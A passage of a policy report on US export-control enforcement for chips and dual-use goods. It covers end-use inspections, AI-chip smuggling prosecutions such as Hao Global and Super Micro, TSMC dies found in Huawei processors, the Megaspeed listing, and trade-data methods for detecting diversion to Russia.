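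Inspections work much better for some goods than for others. A ten-ton machine tool that is bolted to the floor and marked with a serial number is hard to move and easy to identify. Chips are small and interchangeable, and once a factory has soldered them into a product, an officer can see them only by opening it. In a data center, an officer can count the AI chips but can't tell from the racks who is using them remotely.

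One BIS specialist was selecting shipments up to five years old to inspect, and after that long a factory may legitimately have used up or resold the whole order. Advance notice of a visit also gives a recipient that is diverting goods time to prepare, and prosecutors in some criminal cases allege that defendants deceived inspectors.

Officers can learn more than a site visit shows by examining the company's records. A factory that says it has used all 200 converters should be able to show production and sales records for the 50 scanners they would equip. Faking a consistent set of records is harder than stocking a shelf for an inspection. Diaz Trade Law advises exporters to collect delivery confirmations with serial numbers and installation records at the time of sale, which an officer could compare with the goods.

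Visits work best for checking whether a business is real. An officer who visited the empty office of New Matrix, the Chinese company that BIS approved to assemble H200 servers, would have noticed the problem at once. Visits are much less effective against a working factory that uses half of what it orders and passes the rest on. A favorable rating may even help such a factory, because BIS then takes no further action and has a good result on file when the next order comes. Location checks by the device itself could cover some of the time between visits, but only for goods that can report where they are.

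### Checks on arms exports

The State Department inspects recipients of American arms under a program called Blue Lantern. Its officials can check a recipient before granting a license, after granting it but before shipment, or after delivery. In fiscal 2025 they started checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

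Blue Lantern officials rated 27% of closed cases unfavorable, compared with 5.6% of BIS's checks related to Russia. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The most common reason for an unfavorable Blue Lantern rating was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and BIS would normally have rated those unverified. The better comparison is with the 19.5% of BIS checks rated either unfavorable or unverified, though the two agencies chose different kinds of recipients to visit.

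Other Blue Lantern cases went badly because officials had damaging information about a foreign party (29), could not confirm an order or delivery (20), could not establish that a party existed (9), or found no secure storage (5). All the reasons together add up to 118, but only about 95 cases (27% of 350) went badly, so some must have had more than one reason.

The unfavorable share for individual regions varies widely from year to year. It rose from 16.7% to 50% in South and Central Asia and fell from 40% to 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16, so a few cases could produce a change that large.

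Unlike in most BIS checks, Blue Lantern officials can remove a suspicious party from a license or return the application before the weapons leave. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 name matches against their watch list of about 295,000 entities, roughly 445 matches for every check they started. Even for weapons, then, officials have to resolve most warnings by reviewing documents.

### Officers and money

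Export control officers carried out about 88% of BIS's checks in fiscal 2025. The agency had 12 of these officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That works out to about 135 checks each for the year, or two to three a week. The officers also have to meet foreign officials and advise companies.

Later figures don't agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, an undated web page, lists 11 positions, two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the current number at 25 and projects more than 65 if Congress grants the bureau's request for 2027. The bureau planned in 2025 to expand to 30, so the gap may reflect funded positions that have no officer yet.

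For fiscal 2027, BIS asked for $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The plan includes 40 more officers abroad and 290 more enforcement agents. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* also lists 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 engineers. A House Appropriations Committee bill would provide the full amount, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28.

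Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The agents and their support staff would cost nearly $152 million. BIS imposed less than that in civil penalties in both 2024 ($10 million) and 2025 ($108 million), but the $252 million Applied Materials settlement in February 2026 would have covered the cost alone. Fines are a poor measure of how well inspections work, because a visit that stops a diversion may bring in no money.

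If more officers allowed five times as many checks on exports to China, with the same hundredfold targeting, the chance of at least one visit would rise from 0.7% to 3.4% for one suspicious shipment, and from 50% to 97% for 100 of them. BIS would need China to agree to the extra visits, and it would need enough specialists to choose the shipments and close the files. GAO (2025), the audit agency of Congress, has already told the Commerce Department to improve its workforce planning for export controls.

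## How intermediaries hide the recipient

Every company in the converter sale could pass its checks while the chips went to a missile program. Each knows a fair amount about the companies it deals with directly but very little about anyone further along the chain. If the importer lies about the factory, the maker's records are still accurate, because they describe only the sale to Texas.

Each extra company in the chain adds a risk of diversion that the seller can't see. If every company that handles the goods has a 2% chance of passing them to an undeclared buyer, the chance of diversion is 2% with one company and 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, with four. A distributor that has vetted only its own customer would still estimate the risk at 2%. The risk in real chains can be higher, because a concealed recipient can look for an intermediary willing to help.

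American investigators also need local help to gather evidence about a resale in Country B, and the resale may break no local law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a digest of news reports. Singapore does prosecute fraud, so a case there may depend on what the buyer told the seller rather than on where the goods went.

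### Four patterns

Public enforcement records show four main ways for a recipient to stay concealed behind a chain. In the converter sale they would look like this:

| Pattern | What really happens | What the seller's checks find |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | The importer exists to buy for the missile program | A company on no list, with its papers in order |
| Honest distributor, dishonest customer | The Texas distributor is genuine, but the importer lied to it about the factory | From the maker's side, a distributor it has known for years |
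| Rerouting in transit | The chips leave the declared route and go to Country C | A real delivery address in a country that needs no license |
| Genuine end user that resells | The factory builds scanners but sells half its chips | A working factory that would pass a visit |

Front companies are probably the easiest to catch before a sale, because their age, finances and premises may not fit the order. Rerouting leaves traces in shipping records, but usually after the goods have gone. A genuine end user that resells the goods may give no sign of it until someone returns to count them. When an honest distributor has a dishonest customer, the maker can only find out by asking who the distributor sells to, which distributors often prefer not to disclose. Large schemes tend to combine several of these methods.

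### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran his country's uranium enrichment program, and he and his associates also sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya wanted gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. A centrifuge plant requires huge numbers of precisely machined parts.

In 2001, A. Q. Khan's associate in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir, arranged for a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), to make some of the centrifuge parts. SCOPE shipped them to a trading company in Dubai. It said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police largely accepted this in a public report in February 2004. On that account, the customer deceived SCOPE. SCOPE doesn't seem to have hidden its own role, since investigators later found its name on the crates.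 The network concealed the recipient, and few people would have recognized what the parts were.

The parts faced few checks. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on dual-use exports until 2010, and SCOPE's paperwork showed a sale to Dubai, an ordinary trading center. SCOPE did not see the onward shipment from Dubai to Libya.

American and British intelligence agencies exposed the scheme. They had been watching Khan's network for years, and in October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to an Italian port, where inspectors found the parts. By then almost two years had passed since Tahir's arrangement with SCOPE, and about six since the network began supplying Libya.

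### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes chips that other companies design, including most of the world's advanced chips. Since September 2020, US rules have barred it from supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei without a license. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made.

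TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. No court has publicly tested that denial, but the die is strong evidence that TSMC silicon reached Huawei by some route.

Sophgo was on no US restricted-party list at the time, so a name search would not have flagged it. TSMC had the layout of the chip it was making but relied on the customer to say what the chip was for. A private laboratory identified Huawei as the recipient by examining a finished product. It is unclear how long the orders had been running by then, but Huawei had been selling the processor for some time.

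Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so that would be enough for about a million processors before losses in packaging.

The US government first responded with an "is informed" letter in November 2024, which barred TSMC from making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers without a license. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and changed the rules for all foundries.

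### A presumption for foundries

Until then, a foundry could generally rely on the designer's figures for a chip's performance unless a red flag gave it reason to doubt them. In 2023, BIS added Red Flag 19 to warn foundries about any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

In its January 2025 foundry due diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained why a 50-billion-transistor threshold was too weak a check. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limits. A customer can order a die just under the threshold and have a second company package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge even with them. BIS also reported persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries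 and shell companies.

The rule therefore relies on facts that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can learn the finished product's transistor count from the packaging company. If a logic chip comes from an advanced process, roughly 16 nanometers or finer, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled data-center chip. It then needs a license or grounds for overcoming the presumption, and an honest belief that the customer makes something harmless isn't enough.

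A foundry could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because of where it and its ultimate parent are based and because it agrees to supply information that the foundry reports to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
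- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the transistor count.

As BIS wrote the rule, authorized status was temporary. To keep it after April 13, 2026, a designer had to apply for full approval, and it would lose the status 180 days after applying unless it had won approval by then.

Sophgo is based in China and could not have qualified as an authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed evidence about the finished, packaged product. This makes lying harder, because a company must now also deceive the foundry or an approved packager.

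BIS tightened the rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment narrows the options for chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The change presumably most affects designers with Chinese parent companies, which had been relying on transistor counts.

The presumption suits foundries because very few companies can make advanced chips, and each order takes months of engineering work with the customer. BIS conceded that even for foundries the rule could capture a substantial number of low-risk transactions, so it created the lists of approved companies. A similar presumption for every distributor of converter chips would stop much ordinary trade. The rule also depends on knowing who owns the designer. A company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese backer could look eligible, and the reviewers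 who approve designers would have to discover the backer.

### The AI server prosecutions

By November 2026, federal prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Most of the prosecutors' account of these cases is still unproven, but two defendants have admitted central parts of it.

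Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty after an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips. His company, Hao Global, was a front. It had been inactive for a decade before the first purchase and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

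Hao Global's supplier was the computer maker Lenovo, which sells Nvidia chips to other companies. The Wire China, drawing on court documents, reports that Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff the first batch, which cost $10.8 million, was for a user in the United States. It was really for a company in Shenzhen. Because a domestic sale needs no export license, the lie removed the main official check. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license. The chips were on their way to Hong Kong within about six weeks of the first purchase.

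No single company had all the information. Lenovo's staff saw a Texas buyer that named an American user, while banks handled more than $50 million in transfers to Hsu and his company. The money originated in China, and much of it came through accounts in Southeast Asia.

For the next order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after the scheme began. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was incorrect. The smuggling continued by another route until May, when investigators received information about chips in a New Jersey warehouse and sent an undercover agent there. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong had workers relabel the chips and that Benlin Yuan helped the Hong Kong buyer inspect them. Both have pleaded not guilty.

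Lenovo said that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied chip smuggling, told the outlet that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and still depend on the companies that build and sell servers. He asked whether Lenovo should have done more, and on the public facts it probably should have. A lack of business background is one of the oldest red flags on BIS's list, and Hao Global had no trading record to support an order of this size.

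In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert Super Micro servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for itself. Company-1 then allegedly sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

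If the charges are true, the scheme got past at least two of the seller's checks. False documents naming Company-1 as the end user got the orders through internal approval. In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited Company-1's storage sites, where the defendants had allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. According to the indictment, one defendant steered the audit toward a reviewer he expected to be amenable (Quartz, 2026). Some of the replicas were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

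That inspection came too late to find the servers, but surveillance cameras had filmed the preparations. BIS had already frozen shipments to Company-1, which Quartz reports happened within days of the events around the audit. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made officials suspicious. The Indian Express reports that the alleged scheme began around October 2023, so the charges came about 29 months later.

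Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. A law firm it hired found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith. The company dismissed several people in sales, technical support and business development (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*). In a separate inquiry, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro, and the company disputes the complaint.

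This case is difficult for know-your-customer rules because they depend on the seller wanting to know the truth, and the people bringing in the business allegedly wanted to keep it from the compliance staff.

Company-1, which prosecutors did not name in the indictment, may also have been more than a shell. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed people, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company behind part of Thailand's national AI effort, and named Alibaba as one of several end customers. If Bloomberg's sources are right, a seller checking the buyer would have found a real business with a plausible need for AI servers.

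Greg Lui, owner of the California company **Earthmade Computer**, faces charges that describe rerouting in transit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he bought more than $300 million of restricted hardware by claiming that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. Exporting such servers to those countries didn't require a license at the time, though BIS has since closed that gap for most buyers. Freight forwarders then allegedly took the goods on to China.

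One purchase order covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed delivery to Kuala Lumpur, so the export papers would have looked complete. But the indictment cites an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Bank records show that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Payment by a shipping company is a warning sign, but the bank was better placed than the manufacturers to see it. Prosecutors did not bring charges until September 2026.

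Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with exporting Nvidia chips to China since 2023. The front company was called Janford Realtor, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. A business with a real-estate name buying AI chips resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. In another case, three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

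Prison sentences for conspiring to violate export controls can be much shorter than the 20-year maximum that prosecutors announce. In June 2026, a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Singapore has brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors say the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by their supplier, Aperia International. Aperia and three other companies had faced charges since July 2026. These cases do not require the court to enforce American export rules.

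### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may be the largest case, but it is the least settled. US authorities suspect it of helping Chinese companies get access to restricted Nvidia chips. They had disclosed no charges against it by mid-November 2026, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

Megaspeed looked like a real and important customer. It described itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner, and it and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Singapore business filings show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion a year later, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Such fast growth is a warning sign, although new AI cloud companies elsewhere have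 also grown very quickly.

Megaspeed's filings show that Alice Huang, listed under her Chinese name, stopped being managing director in late 2023. But American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive when they visited in June 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A person can run a company without being on its register of directors, so an exporter that relied on the filings could have missed who was in charge.

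Commerce Department officials noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024, within about a year or two of Megaspeed's first large purchases. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and the on-site check took place. After the check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. At the same time it listed six related companies, including Megaspeed's owner, its Malaysian subsidiary and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said the company had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A listing is a trade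 measure and doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime.

The US blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed two weeks after reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had known its client, and Senator Pete Ricketts criticized the Commerce Department for taking so long. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry. Nvidia replied that it had recently formed an export control committee to oversee compliance, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

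The effect of the listing is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, pointed out that BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Since TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, he argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and a listing makes refusal of a license much more likely. That seems right for the most powerful chips, but the omission matters more for weaker ones, which the separate rule doesn't cover.

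The central question is still where the hardware is. Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there sent any of it abroad, and after months of work has not established that the subsidiary did. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Megaspeed announced on November 12 that it had hired a US law firm to take an inventory of its chips. The results could do much to settle the claim that chips went to China, if the count is complete and outsiders can check it. They would not show who has been using the chips remotely, a separate concern about companies that rent out computing power.

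### How many chips get through

Court cases give a partial count of the chips, and prices in the records allow a rough conversion from dollars to chips. Hao Global agreed to pay about $23,000 per chip. The 27 servers in the Earthmade order cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight chips.

| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, chips that reached China | $50 million | 2,200 | Value estimated by prosecutors; guilty plea |
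| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 | Alleged |
| Company-1's purchases from Super Micro | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | Alleged; one of three defendants has pleaded guilty |

The total is about 82,000 chips, nearly all from one case. The figure for that case is probably too high, because the servers included newer and more expensive chips, and prosecutors have not said that every server Company-1 bought went to China. The total also leaves out undetected schemes.

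In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the public evidence is patchy, and much of it consists of press reports of particular deals. Their median for that one year is well above the total in the court cases, which cover more than two years.

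The Financial Times used a narrower method, reviewing sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the trade. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened controls that spring. At $35,000 each, that would be about 29,000 chips, or fewer if most were newer models. Some of these chips may have been in the servers that prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

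None of these figures includes the TSMC dies. If officials are right that there were more than two million, that one failure gave China over ten times as many pieces of silicon as the median estimate for a year of smuggling. Huawei's processors are less capable than Nvidia's, so the gap in computing power is smaller. Most public attention has gone to smuggled servers, but the largest known diversion went through ordinary orders at a foundry.

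Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centers out of smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, and that it does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, agreed that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more used to develop the most advanced models. But he pointed out that research institutes and military users often need far fewer. Even the 2,200 chips that Hao Global got through could be useful to them.

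## Finding diversion in trade data

Court cases and smuggling estimates start from deals that somebody noticed. Trade statistics allow a wider search because customs offices record most shipments by product, value and partner country. A diversion big enough to supply a war can distort the trade totals even if every company's paperwork looks correct.

Russia is the best-studied case. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others banned exports of many dual-use goods to it. Researchers have since tried to measure how many of these goods still arrive, by which routes and at what price.

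### The Common High Priority List

Customs offices sort goods by the Harmonized System, an international set of product codes, rather than by export classification, and they usually share data at the six-digit level. BIS worked with the EU, Japan and Britain to identify the codes that matter most to Russian weapons makers. Their Common High Priority List began with 38 codes in July 2023 and now has 50. The last five cover computer-controlled machine tools, according to the UK government's *Update to the Common High Priority List*. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) links the goods to particular weapons, including the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles and the Orlan-10 drone. The EU also uses the list to decide which sales need a no-resale clause.

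The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russian imports under these codes. The table combines findings from the first two 2026 editions of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026; Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

| Tier | Goods | What changed after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong replaced the Netherlands as the largest supplier, but sells less than the Dutch did |
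| 2 | Wireless, satellite-navigation and passive components | Sweden, the US and Latvia sold more network gear to Russia's customs-union partners |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | China took over; sales from India surged briefly in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold much more |
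| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | China's share rose |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Russia imports more than before the war, mostly from China |

Across the whole list, China's share of Russian imports rose from between 25% and 30% before the war to about 75%.

### Sudden growth

The simplest sign of diversion is a jump in a transit country's imports. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan were worth €263 million in 2021, €1,171 million in 2022 and €2,730 million in 2023, according to the European Commission's *European Union, Trade in goods with Kyrgyz Republic* (2024). For Central Asia as a whole, the Commission's *European Union, Trade with Central Asia 5* records a rise from €9.1 billion in 2021 to €20.3 billion in 2023, and a fall to €18.4 billion by 2025.

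*Trade Redirection and Circumvention Evaluation Ranking (TRACER)* (Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin, 2026) treats trade as excessive when it is more than 20% above its 2019–2021 level. For Kyrgyzstan that would put the threshold at about €330 million, an eighth of what the EU exported there in 2023. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (2024) argues that domestic demand in countries such as Kyrgyzstan cannot explain a boom this large. In 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan refutes reports of thousand percent surge in imports from Europe*, Kyrgyz officials instead attribute the growth to rising demand, the modernization of mines and power plants, and a wider range of consumer imports.

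Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, tested whether an ordinary boom could explain the rise in exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, before and after the sanctions, for these three countries and for the rest of the world. A boom should raise exports of both kinds of goods about equally, but EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20% to 45%. The two kinds had followed similar trends until the invasion, and the difference appeared within weeks of the first sanctions. New routes took two to four months to set up.

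Most of the growth was in cars and machinery, however. EU exports of automotive products to Kyrgyzstan rose from €19 million in 2021 to €732 million in 2023, and those of non-electrical machinery rose from €32 million to €482 million. Integrated circuits and electronic components came to only €4 million. Risinger and Hilgenstock likewise found little evidence of large-scale rerouting of priority-list goods through Russia's customs union, with network gear as the main exception. Central Asia has probably been much more useful to Russia as a source of vehicles and machines than of chips.

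In April 2026 the EU banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. The campaign group Freedom for Eurasia quotes the EU Council as saying it based the decision on trade data that showed a surge in re-exports to Russia (*SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports*, 2026).

Monthly figures for a single group of goods can also show how traders respond to threats. Russia's imports of Tier 3.A goods from India averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. They reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade. The fall fits the model in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a Bank of Finland study, in which threatening foreign firms with sanctions reduces the incentive to re-export. Risinger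 and colleagues think that Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also played a smaller part.

### Mirror statistics

Two customs offices normally record each legal shipment, one when it leaves and one when it arrives. Mirror statistics compare the two records. In the converter sale, $1 million of chips leaves Texas for Country B. If the importer receives the chips and resells them to Country C, Country B still records the import, and its exports to Country C rise. But if someone diverts the chips to Country C before they reach Country B, Country B never records them, and its import figures don't match the American export figures.

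The comparison can be written as

mirror ratio = imports recorded by the destination ÷ exports recorded by the origin.

A normal ratio is close to 100%, or slightly above it, because import values usually include freight and insurance. For Kyrgyzstan it was about a third:

| Trade with Kyrgyzstan | Exports recorded by the seller's side | Imports recorded by Kyrgyzstan | Mirror ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
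| From the EU, 2023 | €2,730 million | €873 million | 32% |
| From China, first quarter of 2024 | $4.80 billion | $1.61 billion | 34% |

The EU exported €1,857 million more than Kyrgyzstan recorded as imports. That gap equals three-quarters of the growth in EU exports since 2021.

Goods sent from Europe to landlocked Kyrgyzstan could go missing in Russia, which trucks can cross to get there. Both countries belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs-free bloc that also includes Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan, so a truck bound for Kyrgyzstan can stay in Russia and leave little trace. Chupilkin and colleagues call this trade "lost in transit".

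The mirror ratio for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan was stable from 2017 to 2021 and fell sharply in 2022. For goods sold to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, it dropped from between 89% and 110% to 30% for vehicle parts, and for engine parts it dropped from 95% to 17%. More than $2 billion of goods a year disappeared in this way in 2022 and 2023. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) puts the missing goods at around half of the abnormal growth in exports.

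Two further comparisons support the explanation. Neutral countries that border the customs union but don't belong to it had a drop only about a tenth as large, plausibly because border officials record goods as they leave the union. India, which has no land border with the union, had no significant increase in missing trade. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods declined somewhat relative to other goods.

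The Chinese gap needs a different explanation, since China borders Kyrgyzstan and can ship goods there without crossing Russia. The figures come from bne IntelliNews' *Discrepancies in Kyrgyzstan-China trade data point to role Bishkek plays for Kremlin* (2024), which suggests that Kyrgyz officials may be reluctant to disclose how much Chinese cargo passes through to Russia. But the article gives no pre-war ratio, so the gap could predate the war. Importers can also create a gap by understating the value of goods to save on duty. *Dynamics of Discrepancies in Russia's Foreign Trade Data*, a study covering 2003 to 2024, links such gaps to trade costs, customs and tax manipulation, and changes in logistics. A gap that opens suddenly and mostly in sanctioned goods is much better evidence of diversion than a large gap alone.

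Estimates of how much this trade matters to Russia differ widely. Chupilkin and colleagues calculate that the extra European exports to the three countries amount to less than 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. Brookings estimates that transshipment through Central Asia and the Caucasus offset at least half of the drop in direct Western exports. The lower figure is the better guide for Western goods, because Brookings counts goods from practically every country, including China and Turkey, and does not set out its calculation. But the lower figure is an average, and for more than 450 product codes the extra exports to the three countries exceeded half of the fall in direct exports to Russia.

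### Names in customs records and parts in weapons

National trade totals can show that goods are being diverted, but not who is moving them, whereas records of individual shipments name the companies involved. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but researchers could still get unofficial copies of its customs records. Those copies became less complete after 2023, and Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin have no data from May 2024 onward.

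The records also leave out trade within the Eurasian Economic Union. A Kyrgyz company that buys European machines and trucks them to Moscow therefore doesn't appear in them, although mirror statistics show some of the largest gaps for Kyrgyzstan. Researchers need both methods to cover routes inside and outside the union.

Investigators can also start with captured or wrecked weapons, taking them apart and reading the makers' marks on the components. TechInsights used a similar approach when it found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor. According to a summary by the FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, 95% of the identifiable foreign parts in Russian weapons come from Western producers.

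The 95% figure counts the brand on the part, while China's 75% share of Russian imports counts the country that shipped it, so the two are compatible. The same summary reports that companies headquartered in sanctioning countries are behind 40% of the priority goods Russia imports, so a Western-branded chip can easily arrive from a Chinese or Hong Kong seller. The 95% also leaves out parts that nobody could identify.

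A recovered part is strong evidence that a component reached a forbidden use, but it doesn't show when Russia bought it, unless a date code shows that it was made after the sanctions. Dutch exports of integrated circuits to Russia rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year, which looks like stockpiling, so Russia may have bought some of the chips in its missiles legally.

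### How much still arrives

Risinger and colleagues found that the value of Russia's priority-list imports fell by more than half for an extended period. According to the FREE Network's summary, these imports totaled $12.5 billion in 2023, 2% below the pre-war level. Mainland China supplied 56.3% of that, Hong Kong 19.3%, Turkey 5.7% and the UAE 4.2%. In *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), Emlinger and Lefebvre found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost volumes for 73% of the priority products by 2023.

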